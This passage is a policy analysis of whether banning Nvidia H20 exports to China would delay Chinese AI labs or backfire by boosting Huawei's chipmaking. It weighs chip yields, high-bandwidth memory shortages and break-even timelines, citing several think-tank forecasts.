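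The delay depends even more on how labs ration chips. In the earlier example, a lab that loses all its inference chips could lose none, a quarter or three-quarters of its research compute, depending on whether it cuts service and finds replacements. With a G of 15, the delay would be zero, 1.3 months or about six months, respectively. The formula also counts all chips as equally useful. If a lab is limited by pretraining, as Tencent's executives suggested, losing H20s would delay its models by less than these figures.

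### Would a ban speed up Chinese chipmaking?

A ban could also backfire by sending Nvidia's customers to Huawei, which would gain revenue, feedback and programmers who learn to use its software. According to an article in the newsletter Geopolitechs, once customers and developers have settled on domestic platforms, Nvidia might be shut out of the Chinese market even if Washington lifted its controls.

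This objection is most convincing on software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented. More users would help fix that, and better software gets more work out of each chip without extra memory or silicon. Rhodium Group reports that Huawei is working on a translation layer that would let programs written for Nvidia's chips run on Huawei's. Huawei did something similar with phones, keeping its operating system compatible with Android apps until developers had written enough new ones.

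Revenue matters less while Huawei can already sell everything it makes. The IFP argues that export controls on chipmaking equipment limit its output. It cites estimates that only 5 to 20% of Huawei's AI processors work when made, compared with perhaps 60 to 80% of Nvidia's. It also estimates that American companies would have 70 times as much high-bandwidth memory as China in 2026. If so, more orders for Huawei's Ascend chips would lengthen the queue but wouldn't lead to many more chips.

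Higher prices can still pay for later expansion. If Huawei sold all 320,000 of the 950DT chips expected in 2026 at the recently quoted $37,000 each instead of $20,000, it would take in about $5.4 billion more. Some of that would go to memory suppliers, and a worldwide memory shortage explains part of the price, but the rest could help build the factories that Huawei lacks.

The objection also assumes that Beijing would let Nvidia compete if Washington did. Chinese officials kept the H20 out themselves, so Huawei got those customers without an American ban. Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to keep supporting domestic chips even when they can buy American ones, because Washington might cut them off again. Selling China chips only slightly better than its own would give them another reason, since each domestic advance would force the United States to offer something better. Anthropic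 points out that China's main chip subsidies began before the controls, and quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow self-sufficiency.

The reply about manufacturing limits will weaken with time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. By then the constraint on Huawei will be starting to shift towards the performance of each chip, because Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will have grown from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028. Without foreign memory the figure could be around 1%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking layers of logic, but the first Ascend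 made this way isn't due until 2030.

Venkat Somala, who wrote this forecast, had called for a ban on the H20 in 2025. Supporters of controls have sometimes underestimated Huawei, as the IFP did in its forecasts for 2026. Optimists about Chinese chipmaking have also been wrong. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who doubt that controls can preserve a performance gap for long, cite Chinese plans to ship advanced HBM by 2026, but no Chinese memory maker was reported to be producing HBM in volume by late November.

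How soon a ban would backfire depends on how much it raised Chinese chip output. In one scenario, a ban deprives China of 1.3 million H20s once but makes Huawei's output each year 10% higher than it would otherwise have been. If Huawei started from its 2026 output and grew by 50% a year, the extra Ascends would replace the lost arithmetic speed within two years and the lost bandwidth in just over five. The 10% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be close to zero while memory is scarce. Break-even would also come later if China would have kept buying H20s every year.

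Until about 2028, the manufacturing limits make a ban unlikely to give China more compute than it takes away. The objection becomes plausible in the early 2030s, when the AI Futures Project thinks China could make large numbers of advanced chips if enforcement stays weak. With strict controls on chipmaking equipment, it expects that to take until the late 2030s. Which period matters more depends on how soon AI becomes far more capable than people. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* treats that timing as central to the whole policy. A few months' delay could matter more than anything Huawei gains later if AI reaches that level by 2028, but the growth of China's chip industry could outweigh the delay if it takes until the late 2030s.
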